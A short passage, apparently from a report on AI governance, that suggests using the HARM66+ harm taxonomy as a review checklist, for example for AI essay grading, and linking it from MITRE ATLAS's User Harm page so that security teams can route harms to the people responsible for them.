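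HARM66+ could supply some of the codes for outcomes. Khan and Prithula also suggest using it as a checklist, and give the example of a university that grades essays with AI. The usual review covers data quality, bias and security, and the checklist adds students' loss of agency and the stress of opaque judgements. A security team reviewing an AI assistant could use the same list to find hazards it should pass to colleagues.

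Links can fail if nobody maintains them or if security teams never open the hazard taxonomy. MITRE could reduce this risk by linking to the taxonomy from the User Harm page in ATLAS, with a note that harm without an attacker belongs in the taxonomy. Whoever runs the taxonomy would then need to send each record to its response owner, who may have no reason to read a security catalogue.
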